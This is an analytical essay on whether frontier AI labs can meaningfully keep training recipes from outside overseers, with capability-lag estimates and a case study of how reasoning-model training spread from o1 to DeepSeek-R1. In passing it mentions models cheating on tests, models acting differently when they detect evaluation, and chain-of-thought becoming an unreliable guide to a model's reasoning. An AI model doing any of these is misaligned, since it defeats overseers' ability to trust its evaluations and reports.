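# Does the fast spread of AI training methods make it pointless to hide them from overseers?

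## What a training recipe is, and the argument against hiding it from overseers

The few companies that train the most capable AI models, called frontier models, publish little about their *training recipes*, meaning the methods, settings, data choices and order of steps that produce a model. The obvious reason is commercial, since a rival with the recipe could skip a lot of expensive trial and error. But the secrecy also shuts out *overseers*, the people and bodies outside a company who check whether its work is safe. Critics argue that rivals learn the important methods within months anyway, so hiding them from overseers protects almost nothing. Defenders of secrecy reply that much of what a company knows stays inside it for years, and that every extra person who sees it could leak it.

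### How a laboratory makes a model

A model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. These strengths are the *weights*, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model's abilities come from training rather than hand-written code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and useful patterns emerge from a great many adjustments. Building a leading system from scratch this way now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

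In the first stage, pretraining, the laboratory trains the network to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers slightly more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but isn't yet a good assistant.

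The pretraining part of a recipe specifies what network to build, what data to train it on and how to adjust its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists many examples. One is the network's architecture, or layout. A "mixture of experts" saves computing power by sending each piece of text through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Another is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into new weights. The number format also matters, because shorter numbers make the arithmetic faster but can make training unstable. The laboratory must also divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger network and more data, and one published result (the "Chinchilla" finding) shifted the whole field towards more data. Much of the work is plain data engineering, such as filtering, removing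 duplicates and using existing models to write new training text.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score might come from a program that checks a sum, or indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and provides the score. The recipe for this stage covers which tasks the model practises on, what earns a reward, which algorithm updates the model, and the order of the steps.

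This later stage has become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from using bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training. A safety-minded outsider would probably ask about this later stage first. If a model had learned to cheat on its tests, for example, they would naturally look at what the laboratory rewarded.

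### Insights, weights and data

RAND calls the valuable part of all this an *algorithmic insight*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar features. They sort insights by whether they apply to pretraining, post-training or running the finished model. The last group includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, so that answers arrive faster. Such techniques count as insights but aren't strictly part of a training recipe, because they are used only after the model has been trained. The definition covers the idea alone as well as the code that implements it.

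It leaves out model weights, raw datasets, and machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a laboratory has packaged that knowledge into its own implementation. A new way of cleaning scraped text therefore counts as an insight, but the text itself does not. Most of the examples above were once new ideas and now appear in textbooks. An insight can drop out of the category once it becomes public knowledge, and the dispute over secrecy is largely about how fast that happens.

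A training recipe combines standard methods that every competent engineer knows, some insights that perhaps nobody else has, and many settings that somebody had to find by experiment. A claim that is true of one part may not hold for the others.

Insights are worth a lot in aggregate. RAND's study cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. But insights are valuable in a different way from weights. Someone who steals a weight file has a working model that same day, while someone who steals an insight has only a better way of building models, which may stay useful for several generations of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF. Someone who had stolen its core techniques before publication could have improved every language model they trained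 afterwards, but would still have needed the chips, data and engineers. Access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but an overseer can see one without the other.

### Who would be doing the seeing

"Disclosure" is ambiguous in this debate because it can mean disclosure to the public, to rival laboratories or to overseers. Publishing a recipe reveals it to all three, but a developer can show it to an auditor in a secure room without revealing it to rivals, unless the auditor leaks it.

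Even supporters of strong oversight don't ask companies to disclose everything to the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, partly because many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and partly because interpreting them takes expertise. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full report, while outsiders would get a summary or a version with the sensitive passages removed. This arrangement has precedents, since companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers on controlled terms.

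Trade secrecy is meant to keep information from rivals. A legal paper, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), traces the trade-secrecy case against mandatory disclosure to the supposed benefit that secrecy encourages firms to invest in new methods by deterring free-riding. A safety auditor doesn't train competing models and so isn't a free rider. By this reasoning, telling an overseer does harm only if the information then reaches a competitor. Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, and a former OpenAI board member, drew a similar distinction when she told a congressional subcommittee that the US government has a critical interest in protecting the leading laboratories' trade secrets and another in monitoring what they build, and that it can pursue both in parallel.

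Overseers include regulators, auditors and evaluators. Regulators act under law, which may let them demand documents. Auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard, ideally across the whole organisation. Evaluators test the models, often for a specific danger such as help with cyberattacks, and many get very little access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe evaluators who can often only send questions to a model and read the replies, and who have days rather than weeks to do it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

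Charnock and colleagues define three access levels so that the options can be compared. At the lowest level, the evaluator can query the model and gets minimal information about it. At the middle level, the evaluator can also see part of the model's internals and gets substantial information. At the highest level, the evaluator has full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model, and gets comprehensive information. Evaluators would learn about the training recipe mainly from this information, which can include details of training data, safeguards and the laboratory's own test results.

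*Embedded evaluators*, who work inside a laboratory, have the most access, close to that of an employee. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company hardware and office space at Anthropic. The arrangement came amid a wider dispute over what such evaluators may publish. OpenAI is offering outside assessors material that comes close to the contents of a recipe. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company told its first group of assessors that they would get source code, training data, technical documentation and conversations with the engineers, depending on the evaluation.

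### The argument, and the reply

The case against hiding recipes from overseers needs four premises:

1. Key methods reach rivals within months, whatever a laboratory does.
2. What overseers would learn is mostly of that kind, and not lasting know-how.
3. Telling overseers adds little to the existing risk of a leak.
4. The few months of lead at stake are worth less than what oversight gains.

If all four hold, withholding recipes from overseers buys little.

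A *lead* here is how long only one laboratory benefits from a method. *Know-how* is skill and experience that no document fully conveys.

The first premise says that methods leak "whatever a laboratory does", which is a stronger claim than that they leak under today's security. *Situational Awareness* (2024) supports only the weaker claim. In its section "Lock Down the Labs", it argues that a spy could pick up the laboratories' algorithmic secrets at a San Francisco party or by looking through the office windows. It concludes that laboratories should protect these secrets better, because they would soon matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. The fact that methods leak now makes secrecy futile only if better security wouldn't help or rivals would find the methods on their own.

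The fourth premise depends on what overseers can do with a recipe. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why examining the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. Models also increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a clean result on the finished model may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

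The premises fit together as a sum. Let *q* be the *added leak risk*: the chance that a secret escapes through an overseer, over and above the chance that it escapes anyway. Let *L* be the value of the lead that such a leak would destroy, and *B* the benefit of the overseer's knowing. Leaving aside the cost of running the arrangement, telling the overseer pays when

*q* × *L* < *B*.

The first two premises imply that *L* is small, the third implies that *q* is small, and the fourth makes the comparison. To use invented numbers, if a method gives a laboratory a six-month lead and showing it to an evaluator adds a 2% chance of a leak, the expected loss is 0.12 months, or about four days. If the secret would instead have lasted three years and the added risk is 10%, the expected loss is 3.6 months, which a laboratory might reasonably consider serious.

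Written this way, the argument is less fragile than a chain of four claims looks. The fourth premise, taken literally, is stronger than it needs to be. If oversight is worth more than the entire lead, telling overseers is worthwhile even when a leak is certain, and the third premise is unnecessary. If telling them adds only 2% to the risk of a leak, it is still worthwhile when the lead is worth almost fifty times as much as the oversight. The argument can therefore hold even if the first premise fails, provided the third holds firmly enough. It fails if the secret would last a long time and the overseer is likely to leak it, or if the recipe is of no use to the overseer.

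Defenders of secrecy dispute those points. Insights can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, according to RAND, and an overseer with broad access to a laboratory may well come across the long-lasting ones. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think safeguards can probably contain it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the same tension between outside access and security as a reason many developers hesitate to open up. Some insights could also make dangerous capabilities easier to reach, in which case *L* includes not only commercial loss but also harm to people who have no stake in the laboratory's profits. Finally, a defender of secrecy can accept that oversight is valuable and still doubt that seeing the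 recipe adds much to it. *B* is only the extra benefit of seeing the recipe, beyond what an overseer could learn by testing the model and reading the laboratory's safety records.

### Two things "moot" can mean

The claim that it is pointless to hide training methods from overseers can mean two things. The strong version is that secrecy has no value, because the methods are effectively public and nobody would lose anything if an overseer leaked them. The weak version is that secrecy has some value, but too little to decide whether overseers should see the recipe.

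If the strong reading is true, the recipe has no value as a secret and the laboratory has no reason to keep it from anyone. It might as well post the recipe on its website, and arguing over confidentiality agreements or redactions would be pointless. But a single method that a rival wanted and couldn't get for a year would be enough to refute the strong reading.

The weak reading still holds despite that counterexample, as long as the added leak risk is low or the benefit of oversight is high. The conclusion that withholding "buys little" needs only this reading. The weak reading is compatible with keeping recipes from rivals and the public. It can also hold for one overseer but not another, or for most of a recipe but not one part of it. Anthropic's terms with METR make roughly this kind of distinction. According to Reuters, the evaluators get about the same access to internal systems as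 the company's own risk assessment teams, but no access to the architecture of its models.

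## What it means for a method to spread, and how the delay is measured

The argument against hiding recipes from overseers starts from the claim that key methods reach rivals within months. "Reach" is a loose word here. *Diffusion*, the spread of a method from the laboratory that found it to others, has at least four degrees:

- *Possibility*: the rival knows that somebody has got the result, so it can be done.
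- *Outline*: the rival knows roughly how, for instance what kind of network or what kind of reward, but not the details.
- *Reproduction*: the rival's own engineers can make the method work on their own machines.
- *Match*: the rival has a model as good as the original.

Just knowing that a breakthrough is possible is useful to other laboratories. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough persuades others that it can be done, and they work hard to match it.

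GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, shows how far apart the degrees of spread can be. Readers of the paper learned on the same day that such a model was possible and roughly how to build it. According to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, seven months later. But the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. DeepMind was a strong laboratory and could match GPT-3 without copying it. The same case can therefore be cited as evidence that methods spread in months or that they take years, depending on whether one counts any model that matches GPT-3 or only a deliberate replication.

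According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew only some high-level facts about the design, such as its use of attention (a technique for weighing different parts of the input against each other). They didn't know the exact architecture, the error measures that training minimised or the training tricks. DeepMind didn't publish these until 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold.

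RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but didn't match it. On one measure it scored about 80 and AlphaFold 2 about 90, according to figures that Epoch's author read off a chart. He also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half the computing power, which may explain some of the gap, rather than missing knowledge. It is still a good example for critics of secrecy, because a few academics achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without seeing its method.

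The step from knowing a method's outline to reproducing it matters most when considering an overseer's access. Once a laboratory releases a model, rivals know that it works and often roughly why, so a leaked document would mainly save them the experiments needed to turn a rough idea into a working method. The lead that a leak would destroy is therefore the time rivals would otherwise have needed to reproduce the method themselves. Nobody publishes that number, since laboratories don't announce that they have copied a competitor. Outsiders can instead measure how long rivals take to match a model's performance.

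### The measured lags

The *capability lag* is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model reaching it. Most published estimates compare closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so people often treat the same figures as a measure of the American lead over China.

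In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the world's leading model by an average of four months. It compared models using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the most recent date when the world's leading model was not significantly better. Epoch AI's similar estimate in October 2025 gave an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

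The word "significantly" makes a big difference to the measured lag. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch's researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This test favors the open model. If they had required its best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By the stricter test, it was at least five months behind at release. But its error range overlaps so much with Gemini 3 Pro's that the two would probably count as level under the looser test.

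US government testers got a larger figure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI borrows its method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

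*p* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*),

where *θ* is ability, *δ* is difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then looks for the date at which leading American models had the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out near GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

On this scale, which CAISI converts into chess-style ratings, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, a leading American model, scored 1260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. The gap varied widely between tests. DeepSeek scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another.

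CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluated a newer Chinese model, released in June. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached much the same result on cyber that month. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. The upper end comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far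 in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these figures. It also doesn't claim that open models will repeat, on the same schedule, the jump in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

Kimi K3 was an early test of that. The day after Moonshot released it in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of front-end coding, or building the parts of websites that users see. A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary joint test of its cyber skills. On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.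 In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's code, the most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run code of the model's own choosing. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so in an average of 20 tasks. The testers did not give the lag in months. Both results can be right, because designing a web page and breaking into a network are different skills, but anyone who saw only the coding ranking would have thought the gap had closed.

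The newest estimates of the lag are towards the long end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gives about seven months on a test of reasoning from photos of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months on cybersecurity (October 2026).

| Source and date | What the lag refers to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models, general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
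| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields together | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models, furniture assembly | about 7 months |
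| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

These rows don't form a trend, since the tests, the models and the rules for "caught up" all differ. But in every row, the lag is a matter of months.

### How much depends on the test

The measured delay for a single model can vary widely depending on the benchmarks used. CAISI notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. It was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which the agency had fixed before seeing any results.

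A likely reason is that developers tune their models towards well-known public tests. Epoch AI says its own estimate may understate the gap for this reason, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may, however, overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models often use an outside hosting company to keep the questions secret, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is. This is less of a concern for CAISI's figures, since its staff ran DeepSeek V4 Pro themselves and first checked that they could reproduce one of the developer's own scores.

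Some comparisons measure a gap in scores rather than in time. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that leading Chinese models were only 3% behind. The estimate rests on one benchmark, on which DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. To convert that gap into months, one would have to know how fast scores were rising.

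A model can also score highly without being useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are even roughly right, followers matched the leaders' scores well before they matched their usefulness.

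### Why a capability lag is not a method lag

Even if the true capability lag is five months, training methods could have spread much faster than that or hardly at all, so the lag doesn't measure how long methods take to spread.

A follower can copy what a model does without learning how its maker trained it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, stronger model. Buck and Anders, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, point out that open-weight developers probably did a lot of this, so the gap in capabilities understates how far behind their algorithms are. A developer that catches up this way may still be unable to make the next advance on its own.

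A follower can also find a different method that works as well. DeepSeek, for example, developed its own techniques for saving memory and for reinforcement learning. In such a case, defenders of secrecy are right that the leader's method didn't spread, but the lag is still short. Critics can reply that secrecy achieved less than it seemed to, because rivals had a substitute. The secret still has some value, since a rival with a good method of its own might do better with both.

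Capability lags are measured from the leading model's release, but the laboratory had the method before then. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. A rival that matched such a model four months after its release would have done so at least eleven months after the leader had the methods. The delay between training and release has become shorter as competition has grown, but it hasn't disappeared. Epoch's estimate also leaves out models without enough public test results, and the leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models.

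All of this makes the capability lag look shorter than the real gap in methods. A shortage of computing power makes it look longer, because a company can understand a method but lack the chips to use it. Epoch AI argues that there would be a measurable lag even if followers knew everything about a new model's methods the moment it came out. They would still have to train their own model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

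The three months are only an illustration, but subtracting them from Epoch's four-month lag leaves about one month. If followers started from nothing on release day, they would have to work out the method, test it and prepare the data in that time. That seems far too short for a complicated recipe. More likely, they were already working along similar lines before the release, or they took a shortcut such as distillation, which doesn't require a full training run from scratch.

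In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), spent together. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for that gap, partly because leaders can borrow from followers too. It also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If methods arrived from the leading laboratories ready to use, MiniMax and Zhipu could presumably skip many of those experiments. This suggests that they often receive something closer to an outline than a working method, though some of the experiments no doubt test their own ideas.

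The same essay compares AI with other industries by citing an economics paper on firms that work on similar technology. A firm's market value rises by 2–3% when the other firms raise their research spending by 10%, so firms outside AI also profit from their rivals' research. But the figure measures how much these spillovers are worth, not how quickly they happen, so we can't use it to judge whether a few months is fast or slow.

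The lag can also change while the secrecy of training methods stays the same. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Chinese lag might grow from between three and six months to about nine. It attributed this to tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips in Asia and stronger defences against distillation. If the forecast comes true, the longer lag won't prove that laboratories had started guarding their methods better, just as the short lags of early 2026 don't prove that the methods had leaked.

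The lags put a limit on the combined effect of all a leader's advantages, including its secrets, chips and data. If open models are four to eight months behind on most tests, then secret methods haven't been enough to keep the leaders years ahead in what their released models can do. That gives some support to the critics of secrecy, but it doesn't show that any particular method has reached a rival. A single method may well stay secret for much longer than the overall lag.

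### What insiders know that outsiders don't

Another approach is to estimate how much better informed people inside a laboratory are than people outside it. In Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck compares having a job at a frontier laboratory, with the private information an employee normally gets, to having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5.

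He reaches his estimate by judgement, considering three kinds of inside information. He thinks the most important is how laboratories train their models to behave safely, including what goes wrong and how they respond. Next is early knowledge of what new models can do, which matters less than it used to because companies now release models soon after finishing them. He ranks algorithms and architecture last. He also asked some laboratory employees, whose median view was similar to his, but he is not very sure of the number and would like to see a proper survey.

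Buck is also an unusual outsider because he talks to researchers at the laboratories all the time, and some of them occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks of important commercial secrets. For a regulator without such contacts, the gap would probably be much longer than 2.5 months.

Buck's figure covers information that helps with safety, which leaves out most of what a competitor would want, so it doesn't measure how long training secrets last in general. He thinks that none of the publicly known changes to model architecture since the first GPT matters for understanding alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. He is similarly unconcerned about the exact mix of training data, which even open-weight developers tend to keep secret, though a competitor might pay a great deal for either. The figure is also a kind of average over many pieces of information,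 some of which reach outsiders the next week and some of which never do.

So the 2.5 months can't show that commercially valuable methods spread quickly. They have more to do with what an overseer gains from access, and on that question they seem to support secrecy, since a well-connected outsider apparently misses little. But some of what Buck does miss is in the recipe. He would like to know how laboratories combine safety training with reinforcement learning for ability, how they train "character" into their models, and whether training puts pressure on a model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer. Such pressure could make that text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. An overseer could learn all of this without seeing the architecture.

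Buck expects the delay to shrink in the short term, as competition forces companies to release their models sooner. If one company pulls well ahead, perhaps because its AI systems are speeding up its own research, it could hold back its best models without falling behind, and the delay would grow. Each month of delay would then also put outsiders further behind, because more would happen in a month.

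## How reasoning models spread after OpenAI's o1

The public record is good enough to trace how one important method, reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, spread from laboratory to laboratory. Lags for the whole frontier can't show how fast a single method spreads. In this method, the model writes out its reasoning at length, a program checks the final answer, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Models trained this way are called *reasoning models*. OpenAI released the first one, o1, without explaining how it was trained. Six months later, at least five other companies had their own.

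### From Q* to R1

OpenAI was working on the method, under the name Q*, by November 2023, and Buck says the company kept it secret for ten months. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it, which would mean the company underestimated the secret's value.

In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced a training algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It raised a small model's score on competition maths problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1, its answer to o1, so it had a central part of R1's recipe seven months before OpenAI released any version of o1. DeepSeek seems to have lacked evidence that this kind of training would work so well on a much stronger model with room to think at length.

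OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Anyone could see that the model reasoned for a while before answering, and that it did much better on maths and coding as a result. OpenAI's announcement didn't give the algorithm, so rivals learned that such a model was possible but had only a rough, ambiguous outline of how to build one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which DeepSeek described its own model, lists several approaches that researchers had tried without matching o1, including models that grade each step of an argument and search techniques borrowed from game-playing programs.

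The first followers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, appeared before the end of 2024. By DeepSeek's figures, QwQ scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, against 74.4% for the September version of o1. Alibaba had clearly understood the general idea but hadn't caught up. A writer at Epoch AI heard a rumour by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and thinks it "doesn't sound crazy".

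DeepSeek released R1, its weights and the paper in January 2025. R1 had caught up with o1 on the maths problems that the method suits best, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 79.2% of o1's December version. It was well behind on a quiz of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%) and on a test of editing code (53.3% to 61.7%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble getting access from mainland China. American agencies now allege that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of American models, according to PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026). If so, DeepSeek caught up so quickly partly by copying those models' behaviour, not just by working out the method.

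The R1 paper revealed far more than OpenAI had. It gave the formula for the algorithm, the rules for rewards, the order of the training stages and two approaches that had failed. A laboratory can't stop a competitor from working out something similar and publishing it, even if it keeps its own staff quiet.

An open replication followed on 17 March 2025, when Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, released an algorithm with the training code and data needed to run it. The team came from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and from universities in Beijing and Hong Kong. They named six laboratories with reasoning models (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI) and complained that none had revealed its actual training recipe. By then people were already using GRPO outside maths. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey from the same month, describes SWE-RL, a system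 that used GRPO to train a model to repair software.

### Four months or fourteen

R1 came out about four months after o1-preview and about fourteen months after the first known work on Q*. The relevant interval depends on when an overseer would have seen the method.

If an evaluator had leaked OpenAI's recipe to a competitor on the day o1 was released, the competitor would have gained at most four months, because DeepSeek had published a working version by January 2025. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI since November 2023 could have done more damage, because competitors hadn't yet seen the product and a leak could have erased up to fourteen months of OpenAI's lead.

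The argument against hiding training recipes from overseers has to count the time a recipe takes to spread from before the model's release, which gives a longer figure. This is because its supporters want overseers inside the laboratory while the company is still using the model internally. Sharing the recipe with an overseer who arrives after release is less risky, but that overseer misses the period of internal use.

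In this respect, the o1 case counts against the claim that key methods reach rivals within months whatever a laboratory does. For ten months OpenAI did little more than keep quiet and hold back the model, and as far as anyone has shown, this kept the method from rivals. Competitors caught up quickly only once they could see the product. Secrecy about the whole project delayed them by ten months, while secrecy about the method after release delayed them by four, and probably less for the strongest rivals.

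Fourteen months is still too high an estimate of how much of its lead OpenAI would have lost through a leak. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how finished the method was in November 2023. A leak then might have given a competitor only an unproven idea, and AI researchers already have plenty of those. The competitor would also have needed time to build its own version. If the rumour about Anthropic is true, at least one rival had the method about ten and a half months after that date. On the other hand, November 2023 is only the earliest date that outsiders know of, so the real starting point may be earlier.

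The difference between the two counts matters less once we allow for the chance of a leak. If showing the method to an overseer raises that chance by 2 percentage points, as in the invented example earlier, the expected loss is about two and a half days on the four-month count and about eight and a half days on the fourteen-month count. A laboratory might accept either. If the increase were 20 percentage points, the expected loss on the longer count would be almost three months, and the laboratory might well refuse to show the method.

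### How DeepSeek trained R1

GRPO is simple enough to set out in full, which is part of the reason it spread. Older methods of reinforcement learning, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a second network to predict how well an answer will turn out. This second network is typically as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO drops it and compares several answers to the same question with each other:

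1. The model writes a group of *G* answers to one question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward. For a maths problem, *r* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program works out each answer's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

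The formula for the advantage of answer *i* is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*₁, …, *r_G*)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r_G*),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore reinforces each correct answer more strongly than it discourages each wrong one. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, because a correct answer gets more weight when fewer answers are correct.

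If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from such a question, however much computing power went into answering it. This mattered a great deal to the people who tried to reproduce R1.

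The advantages then go into the quantity that training tries to maximise. For each group, this is the average over all the answers of

min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *Aᵢ*) − *βD*.

Here *ρᵢ* is the updated model's probability of giving answer *i*, divided by the model's probability of giving it when the answer was written. If *ρᵢ* is 1.1, the answer has become 10% more likely. The "clip" function limits this ratio to a narrow band. With *ε* at 0.2, a good answer adds nothing more to the training objective once it has become 20% more likely, which keeps one lucky group of answers from distorting the whole model. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drift.

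DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to its base model, V3. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024 over the course of training, without any human examples of reasoning to imitate. But it was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages:

- It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
- It applied GRPO to maths, coding, science and logic problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
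- It had the resulting model write a large number of solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on all of them.
- It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

Even a published training recipe is easy to get slightly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers DeepSeek's R1, describes the third stage of R1's training as continuing from the model produced by the second stage, but DeepSeek started the third stage from the base model.

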